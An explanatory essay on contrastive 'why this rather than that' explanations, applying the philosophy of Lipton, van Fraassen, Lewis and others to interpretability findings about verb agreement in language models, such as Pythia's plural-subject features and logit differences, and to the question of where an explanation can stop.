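# Contrastive explanations of model outputs and where explanation ends

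## Why-questions about a model's output

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Philosophers of science call the thing that happened the fact, and the alternative in the question the foil. For a language model, which is a program that continues a piece of text, the fact is the word the model produced and the foil is another word it could have produced in the same place. Researchers can now answer some of these questions by pointing to something inside the model, often what they call a feature, which is roughly a property of the text that the network represents internally. But we can ask "why?" of that answer, and again of the next one, which creates a why-regress. Philosophy and laboratory work both bear on whether the regress has to end and whether a feature is a sensible place to end it.

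### The keys to the cabinet

Suppose a model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". Its scores for three candidate words look like this (the numbers are illustrative and come from no particular model):

| Next word | Score | Number | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 14.2 | plural | present |
| were | 13.8 | plural | past |
| is | 12.9 | singular | present |

The phrase "the keys to the cabinet" is familiar in the field. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used it to show that an English verb agrees with the head of its subject, here "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the last noun before it would get the sentence wrong.

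Suppose a model is given a short prompt with a plural subject and outputs "are". If someone asks why it chose "are" rather than "is", a good answer mentions the plural subject, because the two verbs differ in number but not in tense. If they ask why it chose "are" rather than "were", the plural subject doesn't explain the choice, because both verbs agree with it. The answer has to involve tense. It could be present-tense sentences earlier in the text or, with a prompt this short, whatever in the model's training made the present slightly more likely. The two questions need different answers even though the prompt, the output and the computation between them are the same. Simply asking "why 'are'?" leaves it unclear which question is meant.

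Real verb pairs are more complicated than the table shows. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) warn in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that a single pair such as "is" and "are" brings in properties other than number, since these verbs also help form the progressive ("are missing"). They therefore measured number agreement over 367 verb pairs.

### How a model arrives at its scores

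A language model works on tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. Pythia-70m, the small open model that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The way words are divided into tokens has little to do with grammar. "Goes" is one token and "go" is another, and their token numbers don't show that they are related. Nothing in the input marks "keys" as the plural of "key" either, so the model must have learned that in training.

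For each token, the model looks up a stored vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in Pythia-70m). The vector then passes through a series of layers, six in this model, and each layer adds something to it. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Agreement needs both, since information about number starts at "keys" and has to reach "cabinet", the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

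The numbers computed along the way are activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine how one set of activations turns into the next, and they are the same for every prompt. Training set them beforehand, adjusting them in many small steps so that the model gave more probability to the words that came next in a large body of text.

At the end the model compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result of each comparison is a score, the logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

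p(are) = e^14.2 / (e^14.2 + e^13.8 + e^12.9 + …)

If the three verbs were the only tokens, "are" would get 51%, "were" 35% and "is" 14%. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other tokens also get some probability, so all three figures shrink. The ratio between any two of them stays the same because both probabilities are divided by the same sum, which cancels. This leaves p(are)/p(is) = e^(14.2 − 12.9) = e^1.3, or odds of about 3.7 to 1. The logit difference between "are" and "were" is 0.4, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1.

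This makes the logit difference a natural measure for a contrastive question. Anything that raises two logits by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, just as the plural subject does not favor "are" over "were". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this measure for "are" and "is" after "The teacher" and "The teachers". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used it on sentences with the same structure as the one about the keys. In pythia-1b, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, the correct verb's logit was higher by 3.48 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. The difference in the illustration is much smaller, at 1.3.

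### Features and sparse autoencoders

The answer "because the subject is plural" describes the sentence, so explaining the model also requires finding what in its activations corresponds to plurality. This is hard to do by examining single neurons, the individual entries in a layer's activations, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

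Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. The more strongly the activations match the pattern, the more strongly the property is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a structure a feature only if it predicts when a concept is present and changing it changes the behaviour connected with that concept. For example, a plural-subject feature should be high on "keys" and low on "key", and turning it down should move the model towards "is". In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings researchers have given "feature", including single neurons and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

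A network may represent far more features than it has neurons in a layer, with directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, known as superposition, as a hypothesis that still lacks proof for large language models. It is the main motive for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

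x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on a given input. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. The error is the part the dictionary doesn't capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which is only a candidate feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents in Pythia-70m that were high on plural nouns, and when they removed these from the subject, the model switched to singular verbs. They also found a latent that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they turned it up by hand, but played no part in how the model ordinarily handled sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees…", where the next verb must agree with "dogs". To explain an actual output, a latent must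 have helped produce it, and turning the latent up by hand doesn't show that it did.

They also found that nearly all the latents that mattered for number marked the plural, and the same held in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The singular seems to be the default. In Pythia-70m, the most important mechanism was a plural noun suppressing a latent that otherwise promotes singular verbs. So "because a plural-subject feature was active" is a realistic answer to "why 'are' rather than 'is'?", though the feature works partly by suppressing "is". For "The key to the cabinet", the answer to "why 'is' rather than 'are'?" may be that nothing suppressed the singular default.

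### Asking "why?" of the answer

If the activity of a plural-subject feature explains a model's output, we can then ask why the feature was active. Its activity was the explanans (what does the explaining) and is now the explanandum (what needs explaining). This new question has two readings. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, separate etiological explanation, which looks to earlier causes, from constitutive explanation, which looks at a thing's parts and their organisation. The two differ in more than emphasis because, on their account, parts do not cause the wholes they belong to. For example, speaking the first half of a sentence is part of speaking the sentence, not a cause of it.

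On the first, etiological reading, an explanation traces the output back through its causes. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues traced most of the agreement signal along one route that runs through ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in a late layer, and eight neurons at the final position. When they replaced the activations on this route with those from the sentence with the opposite number, the gap between the two verbs moved 83% of the way to its value for that other sentence. So number information was present at "cabinet" because the head had brought it from "keys". It was present at "keys" because of the vector the model looked up for that token, which it looked up because the token was in the prompt. Solinsky and Pakhomov place the end of this chain at the table of stored vectors, writing that "nothing is upstream" of it.

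This chain ends because of how the model is designed. Barez and colleagues describe a model's computation as a directed acyclic graph, a network of steps in which influence runs one way without looping back. The number of layers is also fixed, so any path from a logit back to the input has a limited number of steps. When a model writes a long text, each word it produces becomes input for the next pass, so the chain can run back through many passes, but it ends at the original prompt. The chain can still be long, and there are enormously many paths.

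The forward pass takes the prompt and the weights as given. The prompt came from a person or another program, so asking why it was written leads outside the model. The weights came from training, and why training produced them is still an open question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish asking why a model did something on a given input from asking why it developed the behaviour in the first place, and argue that the field has neglected the second question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise finds that researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and much less how and why those mechanisms form.

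Why a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects and why it does so through a particular head are evidently separate questions, as the agreement circuit illustrates. Early in training, at steps 256 and 512, the models that Yao and colleagues followed gave the singular verb the higher score regardless of the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b got 99% of sentence pairs right. Its behaviour then changed little, but the circuit behind it kept changing. Two heads in one layer carried the signal at first, and by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first, diffuse circuit served as scaffolding for the later one, but say that they have not explained the change.

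Questions about training also have foils, often unstated. Biderman and colleagues give the example of asking which training texts are responsible for a behaviour. One method estimates each text's influence if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again, while another estimates its influence on this particular model in the actual run. Texts that come late in a run have more influence, so the two methods can give different answers, and researchers often conflate them.

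On the constitutive reading, the question is what the feature is made of. It is easy to list the numbers that define its direction over neurons, but harder to tell whether "plural" consists of narrower features. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found several plural latents at the input rather than one. One was strongest on words for people, one on inanimate objects such as lamps, clocks and boxes, and one on art and religion (poems, churches, saints). These may be parts of a plural feature, or the model may have no such feature and "plural" may be a label that people put on a group of latents. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, a single latent dominated in every type of sentence tested, so the right division may differ between models.

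Nothing in the architecture stops this line of questions. Any direction is a sum of other directions in infinitely many ways, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Choosing among decompositions therefore requires a criterion beyond arithmetic. Povich and Craver say that decomposition continues until no relevant or practically salient parts remain, so the stopping point depends in part on the investigator's aims. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, similarly define an atomic unit as one that receives no further decomposition "within the chosen explanatory interface". Olah and colleagues had made the bolder claim, which they labelled speculative, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

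This leaves three questions. Does a foil change only the wording of a request, or also which facts count as an answer? Can an explanation properly stop at a feature that is itself unexplained? The philosopher Peter Lipton thought that explanations in general can stop this way. And what would make a feature basic, rather than just the smallest thing that present tools can pick out? We should not expect one answer to settle all three. Even a plural feature with no parts would not explain why the model wrote "are" rather than "were", since both verbs are plural. A feature that splits into narrower ones, such as features for people and objects, may still be enough to explain why it wrote "is".

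## Philosophical accounts of "why this rather than that"

Most philosophers who have written about foils think that a foil changes which facts answer a why-question. They disagree about how it does so and about whether a why-question without a foil is complete.

Fred Dretske began the discussion in 1972 with a paper on contrastive statements, and about a decade later Alan Garfinkel and Bas van Fraassen applied the idea to explanation. In Garfinkel's best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly.

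### The form of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, asks why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is giving the apple back to Eve, but a bad one if the foil is eating a pear. Hitchcock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines an Adam so hungry that he would have eaten the first edible thing Eve handed him, a pear as readily as an apple.

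On van Fraassen's analysis, three things together fix which question someone is asking:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact, X is the contrast class, which contains the fact and its foils, and R is the relevance relation, which settles what sort of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" may want a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

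Someone who answers "because A" makes four claims: P is true, everything else in X is false, A is true, and A stands in the relation R to P and X. Anyone who asks the question already assumes the first two. If Adam also ate the pear, the second is false, so nobody can say why he ate the apple rather than the pear.

This cleared up an old puzzle about paresis, a brain disease that develops in a small minority of people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis seems to explain paresis, yet most people with syphilis never get it. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son has the disease. If the foils are her other sons, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But if the conversation has just turned to his country club, where every member has a history of untreated syphilis, the foils are the other members and the question has no answer.

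Van Fraassen was less sure how to tell a good answer from a bad one. The logician Bengt Hansson had proposed that an answer A is good if, given A, the fact is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by Hansson's rule the vitamin would explain the recovery even if it had no effect on colds. Van Fraassen preferred to judge an answer by whether it shifts probability towards the fact and away from its foils, though he gave no exact formula for this.

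The relation R caused more trouble because van Fraassen put few limits on it. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that his theory lets almost any truth explain almost any fact. Khalifa discusses this objection in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*. Causal accounts avoid the problem by requiring the answer to name a cause of the fact, but every event has many causes, so these accounts also need a way to select which one to name.

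### Three accounts and five test cases

A foil is incompatible with the fact if the two could not both have happened, as when we ask why Johnson rather than Christie won a race. It is compatible if both could have happened, as when we ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton used compatible foils to argue against two accounts of contrastive explanation and for his own.

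On the exclusion account, we explain the fact by itself and then point out that, since it happened, the foil could not. Lipton associates this approach with Dennis Temple, who argued in 1988 that to explain "P rather than Q" is just to explain "P and not Q". The second step fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Yet the contrast clearly has an explanation if only Smith had syphilis.

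The exclusion account also fails when the fact and the foil are incompatible. Johnson's victory ruled out victories by Christie and Williams, so on this account whatever explains why Johnson won also explains why he won rather than either of them. But if Johnson and Williams both run well at high altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains only why Johnson rather than Christie won. The account would also wrongly let a plural subject explain why a model wrote "are" rather than "were", because the subject helps to explain "are" and writing "are" rules out writing "were" in the same place.

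Temple's own formula works better for Smith and Jones, because we can explain separately why Jones stayed healthy. It works no better for the race because, as Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P when P rules out Q, so the foil adds nothing.

David Lewis gave foils a larger role. In *Causal Explanation*, he held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which in our world is either infinite or "merely enormous". To explain why P rather than Q, he required a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979. Monash's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends was also a cause of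 the visit, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because he had good friends at Oxford too and the same wish would have helped bring him there.

Lewis's test gives the right result for the race but is too easy to pass when the fact and foil are compatible. Suppose Smith and Jones both had untreated syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, but if Jones had developed paresis too, Jones's own syphilis would have caused it. So Smith's syphilis passes the test, although it can't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

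The same problem arises with incompatible foils if we suppose that Oxford also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still helped bring him to Monash and still would not have brought him to Oxford, so it passes the test again. But with both invitations, the one from Monash no longer explains why he chose Monash rather than Oxford.

A natural repair is to require the answer to cite a cause of P of a kind that would not have caused Q. This correctly rejects the Monash invitation as an explanation when both universities invite Lewis, since an invitation would also have been among the causes of his going to Oxford. Now suppose that Lewis goes only where he is invited, and that only Monash invited him. Had he gone to Oxford, an invitation would still have been among the causes, because he would have needed one to go. The repaired test therefore rejects the Monash invitation here too, although in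 this case it is a good explanation.

Lipton's difference condition concerns what actually happened in the two cases. An explanation must cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the foil's case. He modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the one relevant difference. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones had no syphilis, and the invitation from Monash explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford sent none.

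Of the three accounts, only Lipton's agrees with the ordinary verdict in all five of these cases:

| Contrast | Proposed answer | Ordinary verdict | Exclusion | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, not Jones, got paresis | Smith had syphilis; Jones did not | explains | fails | explains | explains |
| Smith, not Jones, got paresis | Smith had syphilis; so did Jones | fails | fails | explains | fails |
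| Monash, not Oxford | Monash invited him; Oxford did not | explains | explains | explains | explains |
| Monash, not Oxford | Monash invited him; so did Oxford | fails | explains | explains | fails |
| Monash, not Oxford | he wanted to be near friends; he had them in both places | fails | explains | fails | fails |

### What the comparison holds fixed

According to Lipton, we bring in Jones to learn about Smith because Jones stands in for a version of Smith who stayed healthy. Ideally we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he never got paresis, but we can't observe that world, so we use the most similar actual person.

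We could instead ask directly what would have been different in Smith's past if he had not become ill, but questions that go backwards from a changed effect to its causes are usually too vague to answer. If Johnson had not won the race, for example, many earlier things might have been different.

A foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It narrows down the ways the fact could have failed to happen, which Garfinkel called a "limited negation". For example, Johnson losing to Christie is more definite than Johnson losing somehow. It also holds constant whatever the two cases share. Comparing this year's famine in India with earlier years, when food reserves were just as low, leaves the drought as the answer. Comparing India with other countries that had the same drought leaves the lack of reserves. The comparison holds the shared conditions constant even if the questioner doesn't know what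 they all are.

Lipton thought contrastive explanations were more useful than complete ones for some purposes. If a car is belching black smoke, a full list of conditions sufficient for the smoke will include many that also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might just stop the car. An answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is more likely to identify the fault.

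Experiments on language models make the same kind of comparison. To explain why a model wrote "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", researchers need a run where "is" fits, so they also give it "The key to the cabinet" and look for differences between the two runs. Explaining why it wrote "are" rather than "were" would take another comparison, such as the same words after a passage in the past tense.

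Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple. He gave no rule for deciding which missing event is the "corresponding" one. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that missing invitation has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. People can usually tell which absence matters, but Lipton wanted a principle. He also left open whether a mere absence is enough, or whether the missing event must be one that would have helped cause the foil.

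Then there are foils with no second case to look at. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and no second thermometer comes into it. Similarly, if a field deflects a particle that would otherwise have gone straight, the field made the difference, but there is no other particle to compare. Lipton suspected that such cases needed a counterfactual element, meaning a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and he left it undeveloped. (Miller, a computer scientist, later took Lipton's fact and foil into formal causal models.)

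Finally, two cases seldom differ in only one respect. Several differences may contribute to the same outcome or counteract each other, and the condition doesn't specify how many of them an explanation must mention. This is normal for neural networks, because changing "keys" to "key" in a prompt can alter thousands of activations at once.

In 1994, Eric Barnes added a requirement for the question itself. As Khalifa reports it, "P rather than Q" needs explaining only if P and Q are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. This excludes nonsensical pairings such as "2 + 2 = 4 rather than London is in Asia". Two candidate next words easily meet the requirement, since one run of the network produces the scores for both.

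Khalifa considers causal requirements of this sort too narrow, and borrows an example from Lipton. If someone throws a bundle of sticks spinning into the air and we freeze the scene, more sticks will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in any compass direction but vertical in only two ways. Barnes's requirement allows the question of why this is so, because the same throw could have produced an even spread. But the answer is a geometrical fact, not a cause, so Lipton's difference condition doesn't cover it. At best, the condition describes causal explanations, which are the kind most researchers studying model outputs want.

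### Explaining by what did not happen

Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, ask what separates the few absences that explain something from the many that don't. For example, some milk went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had, but nobody would explain the sour milk by her failure to act.

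Lewis accepted all such absences as causes. He thought it strictly true that we are alive at this moment because there is no nerve gas in the air, but that such truths are rarely worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues think the foil can exclude most absences from the start. Lipton's condition, as he worded it, requires something present in the fact's history and missing from the foil's. Lavelle and colleagues also allow the answer to be something missing from the fact's history and present in the foil's. For example, if Roger got scurvy on a voyage and his twin Giles did not, the difference may be that Giles ate fresh fruit and vegetables and Roger ate none.

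They support the change by swapping fact and foil. Suppose one person on a beach dives in to save a swimmer, and another stays on the sand. If confidence in the water explains why the first dived in when the second didn't, then lack of confidence explains why the second stayed when the first dived in. Any contrast can be reversed this way, so explanations by absence should be about as common as explanations by presence. On their view, every contrastive explanation relates a target difference, which we want to explain, to an accounting difference, which explains it.

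Contrast helps explain the singular default in Pythia-70m. The model writes "is" rather than "are" because no plural latent is active, but thousands of other latents are inactive too. The foil, "are", identifies the plural latents as the relevant ones because their activity leads the model to write "are" in the matching plural sentence.

Lavelle and colleagues also describe a test for such answers, which they call difference closure. The researcher makes the fact's history match the foil's in the respect cited and sees whether the foil's outcome follows. Someone who blames a houseplant's death on a lack of water is wrong if the plant had a fungal disease that would have killed it anyway. Yao and colleagues in effect ran this test when they swapped activations along the agreement route in pythia-1b. The gap between the verbs moved most, but not all, of the way, so the route leaves some of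 the difference unexplained.

Lavelle and colleagues' solution is less complete than it looks, because it relies on the kind of expectation they criticised other accounts for using. Daisy's plant died because she didn't water it. To exclude everyone else's failure to water it, they take the foil to be a plant that lives on under Daisy's care. That description already includes an expectation about whose job it was to water the plant.

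Lavelle and colleagues also acknowledge that an incompatible foil has no actual history, so someone must construct one and decide where it branches from real events. Clover says she forgot the milk because of a phone call about a job interview. We could start the alternative history at the fridge or at the phone call, and they suggest that the phone call might be the better explanation. So even with a fixed foil, it can be unclear how far back an answer should go.

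### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Contrastivists hold that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody states it. Their main argument is that questions that don't state one are ambiguous. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could mean green rather than yellow, burning rather than not burning, or this sample rather than another, and each version needs a different answer.

Khalifa adds an argument about why people ask for explanations, comparing such requests to a roommate's complaint about dirty dishes. In both cases, someone is challenged on a commitment and must show that they are entitled to it. When Copernicus said the Earth moves, his critics replied that the stars should then seem to shift position over the year, which nobody had observed. He therefore had to explain why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, and he answered that they were much further away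 than people had assumed. On this view, the foil is whatever someone could reasonably have expected in the circumstances.

Paul Humphreys and, following him, Paul Markwick objected that a person can want to know why the flame was green without wondering why it wasn't red or any other colour. The usual reply is that the foil is then "not green". Gijsbers accepted this reply in *Explanation and determination* (2011) because it allows a single theory to cover all explanations. Shan records that by 2018 Gijsbers saw the reply as a move made only to save contrastivism.

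Michael Strevens goes further and argues that the reply defeats itself. In Shan's simplified version of the argument, explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, which isn't required to explain why P. This isn't very persuasive, since not-P failing to occur is just P occurring. Markwick's objection seems stronger to me because it appeals to a kind of curiosity that people do seem to have.

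The opposing view is that contrastive explanations reduce to ordinary ones. Lipton objected that his preference for contemporary plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it didn't explain why he went to the theatre at all. John Carroll, who defends Temple's approach, replied that the preference explains both. Gijsbers answers with a man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. His preference would explain his choice between the two plays, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason he saw *Jumpers*.

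Christopher Hitchcock's reduction, from 1999, survives this example. To explain why P rather than Q, he proposed, is to explain why P, given that either P or Q is true. The theatregoer may take it for granted that he saw one of the two plays. In Hitchcock's probabilistic version, A is relevant to the contrast if it changes the probability of P once we assume "P or Q":

p(P | A, P or Q) ≠ p(P | P or Q)

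The same analysis applies to language models. The illustrative logits of 14.2 for "are" and 12.9 for "is" give "are" a probability of 79%, given that the next word is one of the two, whatever the other tokens' scores. The probability of "are" is 60% given that the next word is "are" or "were". If a plural subject adds the same amount to the logits of "are" and "were", the first probability rises and the second does not change. Shan doubts that Hitchcock's analysis settles the dispute in favor of either side, since a contrastivist can say that "given P or Q" is another way of stating the foil.

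Gijsbers uses the same idea to compare how hard questions are. A question becomes harder, or at least no easier, as the fact becomes more specific or the foil more general. For example, "Why did she go to a play rather than read this particular novel?" is easier to answer than "Why did she go to a play rather than read any book?" On this scale, "why P rather than not-P?" is the hardest question about P, because its foil includes every alternative incompatible with P.

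The case of Smith and Jones looks like an exception. Explaining why Smith rather than Jones has paresis requires saying something about Jones, while explaining Smith's illness alone does not. Gijsbers replies that this is two questions, why Smith became ill and why Jones stayed well, and that we answer both with the same generalisation about syphilis. He calls such a pair a "contrast of parallels" and thinks Lipton and Carroll were wrong to treat it as a single explanation with one fact and one foil.

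In a 2018 proposal that Shan describes, Gijsbers tries to end the dispute by treating a contrastive explanation as one part of a full explanation, which would answer every contrastive question about the fact. He counts both as explanations and thinks the remaining disagreement is only about how to use the word "explanation". But he concedes that nobody ever gives a full explanation. Shan objects that the idea of a non-contrastive explanation then seems empty, and that even ordinary contrastive explanations contain further contrasts.

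Van Fraassen would also have rejected the ideal of a full explanation. He argued that an all-knowing being would have the information to answer any particular why-question, but that this information would not itself be an explanation, because something explains only relative to a contrast class and a relevance relation. This matters for the why-regress because, if explanations are always relative to a foil, an answer that stops at a feature may be good enough for the question someone asked, even though much about the output remains unexplained. Any such answer would be unfinished if explaining an output meant giving everything that made a difference to it.

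### Contrasts in the answer

Some philosophers argue that the explanans needs a foil too. Hitchcock (1996) noted in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* that work on contrast in causal claims and in explanations had developed almost separately, and he brought the two together in one probabilistic account. Gijsbers gives the general form as "A rather than B, because C rather than D". Robert Northcott has argued that causation itself has this structure, relating two facts and a set of alternatives to each.

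We can hear the second contrast in how people stress their answers. Asked why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it, we say "because he was *hungry*", meaning hungry rather than not hungry. Asked why Adam rather than someone else ate it, we say "because *he* was hungry", meaning Adam rather than someone else. Neither answer makes sense if we swap them.

Gijsbers's best evidence is an old counterexample about salt. Someone explains that a lump of table salt dissolved in water because a wizard had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. Both statements are true, but the explanation is bad because salt dissolves with or without the spell. Suppose, however, that the wizard's apprentice meant to put silicon dioxide in the water and picked up the jar of enchanted salt by mistake. If he asks why the lump is dissolving, "because it is enchanted salt"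 is a good answer, since the contrast is now with silicon dioxide, which would not have dissolved.

"Because a plural-subject feature was active" therefore also needs a "rather than" clause. It might mean that the feature was active rather than inactive, or that this feature was active rather than a singular-subject feature. The first reading fits Pythia-70m better, since the singular seems to be the default in that model.

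When the answer to a why-question contains a contrast, that contrast becomes the next thing to explain. The model wrote "are" rather than "is" because its plural feature was active rather than inactive. The feature was active rather than inactive because the prompt had "keys" rather than "key", and the prompt had "keys" rather than "key" because its writer had several keys in mind rather than one. Each step leaves out whatever the two cases share. The chain never explains why the model has a plural feature at all, since it has one whichever noun it reads. Asking that requires a new foil, such as a network with different training.

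A chain of contrastive explanations can end at a difference that no earlier difference explains. Van Fraassen gives the example of radioactive decay, where we can explain why a uranium atom decayed by citing the kind of atom it is, but not why it decayed at this moment rather than another. Something similar can happen with language models, because the software that runs them often picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If "are" had a 51% chance and "were" had 35%, the scores explain why "are" was more likely, but its appearance this time also depended on the random number the software drew.

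## Philosophical arguments about where explanation can stop

Few chains of explanation get as far as a random number. Most stop much earlier, at a fact that has an explanation nobody has given. There is an argument that an answer of this kind explains nothing, and it needs only three premises:

1. A fact can explain something to us only if we understand why that fact holds.
2. We understand why a fact holds only if we have an explanation of it.
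3. Nobody has explanations that go back for ever or run in a circle.

Suppose a model wrote "are" rather than "is" because its plural feature was active. By the first premise, this explains the output to us only if we understand why the feature was active. By the second, we then need an explanation of why it was active, and the word "keys" in the prompt might supply one. But the same two premises apply to the presence of "keys", and to whatever explains that. By the third premise, we eventually reach a fact that we can't explain. Since we don't understand that fact, it can't explain the next one in the chain, so we don't understand that one either, and so on up to "are". The same reasoning applies to any explanation, so the three premises imply that nobody has ever explained anything.

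That conclusion is absurd, so the argument must contain a mistake. The third premise looks safe. Kappes (2023), in *Empty-Base Explanation*, describes the ways to respond to a child who keeps asking "why?": admit ignorance, claim that no explanation exists, give circular answers, or keep answering and hope that the child tires first. The last option only postpones the problem, because nobody can give infinitely many answers. Philosophers have instead questioned the first two premises and the unstated assumption that explaining a fact always requires a further fact.

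### Why the regress is harmless

Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, rejects the first premise. In his example, the moon always keeps the same side towards the Earth because it takes as long to spin once on its axis as to orbit the Earth. Why the two periods are equal is an excellent question, but a different one. (The Earth's gravity raised tides in the moon that slowed its spin until the periods matched.) Someone who has never heard of these tides can still understand why we see only one side. Lipton therefore calls the regress "benign". He argues that understanding isn't like a substance that passes from an explanation to the thing it explains, so the chain doesn't have to start with something we already understand.

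A defender of the first premise could reply that such a person has only half an explanation, but the tides matter here only because they made the periods equal. If the periods had matched by coincidence, the same side would still face us for the same reason. Learning about the tides therefore answers the second question without changing the answer to the first.

The first premise probably seems plausible because it resembles a true one, that we must know the explaining fact. Lipton illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with a computer adviser who tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented. If you trust the adviser, you know that the disk is fragmented but not why. You can still use the fragmentation to explain why your computer is slow.

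Lipton then used the regress as a test. He took five ideas of what an explanation gives us and asked whether each one lets an unexplained fact explain anything. He also asked whether each one keeps knowing apart from understanding, and whether it allows "self-evidencing" explanations, in which the thing we explain is an essential part of our evidence for the explanation. For example, a galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light is redder, although the redder light is how astronomers know that it is moving away. His results were:

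| What an explanation gives us | Keeps knowing apart from understanding | Lets unexplained facts explain | Allows self-evidencing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reason to believe the fact | no | no | no |
| familiarity | yes | no | no |
| a place for the fact in a wider pattern | yes | maybe | yes |
| a demonstration that the fact had to hold | yes | no | yes |
| information about its causes | yes | yes | yes |

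The idea that explanations give reasons for belief fails the regress test because a reason for belief usually needs another reason behind it. If I have no grounds for thinking that the moon's periods of rotation and orbit are equal, their equality gives me no grounds for believing anything else. The idea that explanations make things familiar also fails the test if only familiar facts can explain and familiar facts are the ones we already understand. The moon is a counterexample to this second idea, since its equal periods are stranger than the fact they explain, which is that we always see the same face. Lipton notes that most people see nothing puzzling about the moon's face until they hear about the periods.

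His "no" for the fourth idea seems too harsh, and he is more hesitant in his discussion than in the table. The idea fails only if a fact must be necessary, or known to be necessary, before it can make another fact necessary. Someone could instead say that the same side of the moon has to face us if its periods of rotation and orbit are equal, whether or not they had to be equal.

The causal view of explanation handles the regress of whys easily, because we can know that one thing caused another without knowing what caused the first. Lipton favours this view, though he admits that philosophers have no satisfactory account of causation. He replies that the same point applies here, since we can use causes to explain other things before anyone has explained causation.

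Lipton assumed that the first premise is false when he set the regress test, so the test's results can't count as evidence against it. The evidence against it comes from the moon example and the many everyday explanations like it. If he is right, "because the plural feature was active" can explain "are" to someone who doesn't know why the feature was active, though they must know that it was active and that it helped to cause the output.

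### Stopping where a field stops

In his reply, Lipton lets an explanation stop at an unexplained fact, but he doesn't say which facts are good places to stop. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) examines where neurobiologists and molecular biologists stop. It defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and a description of them stops, or "bottoms out", at the parts that a scientist, research group or field accepts as basic enough for its purposes.

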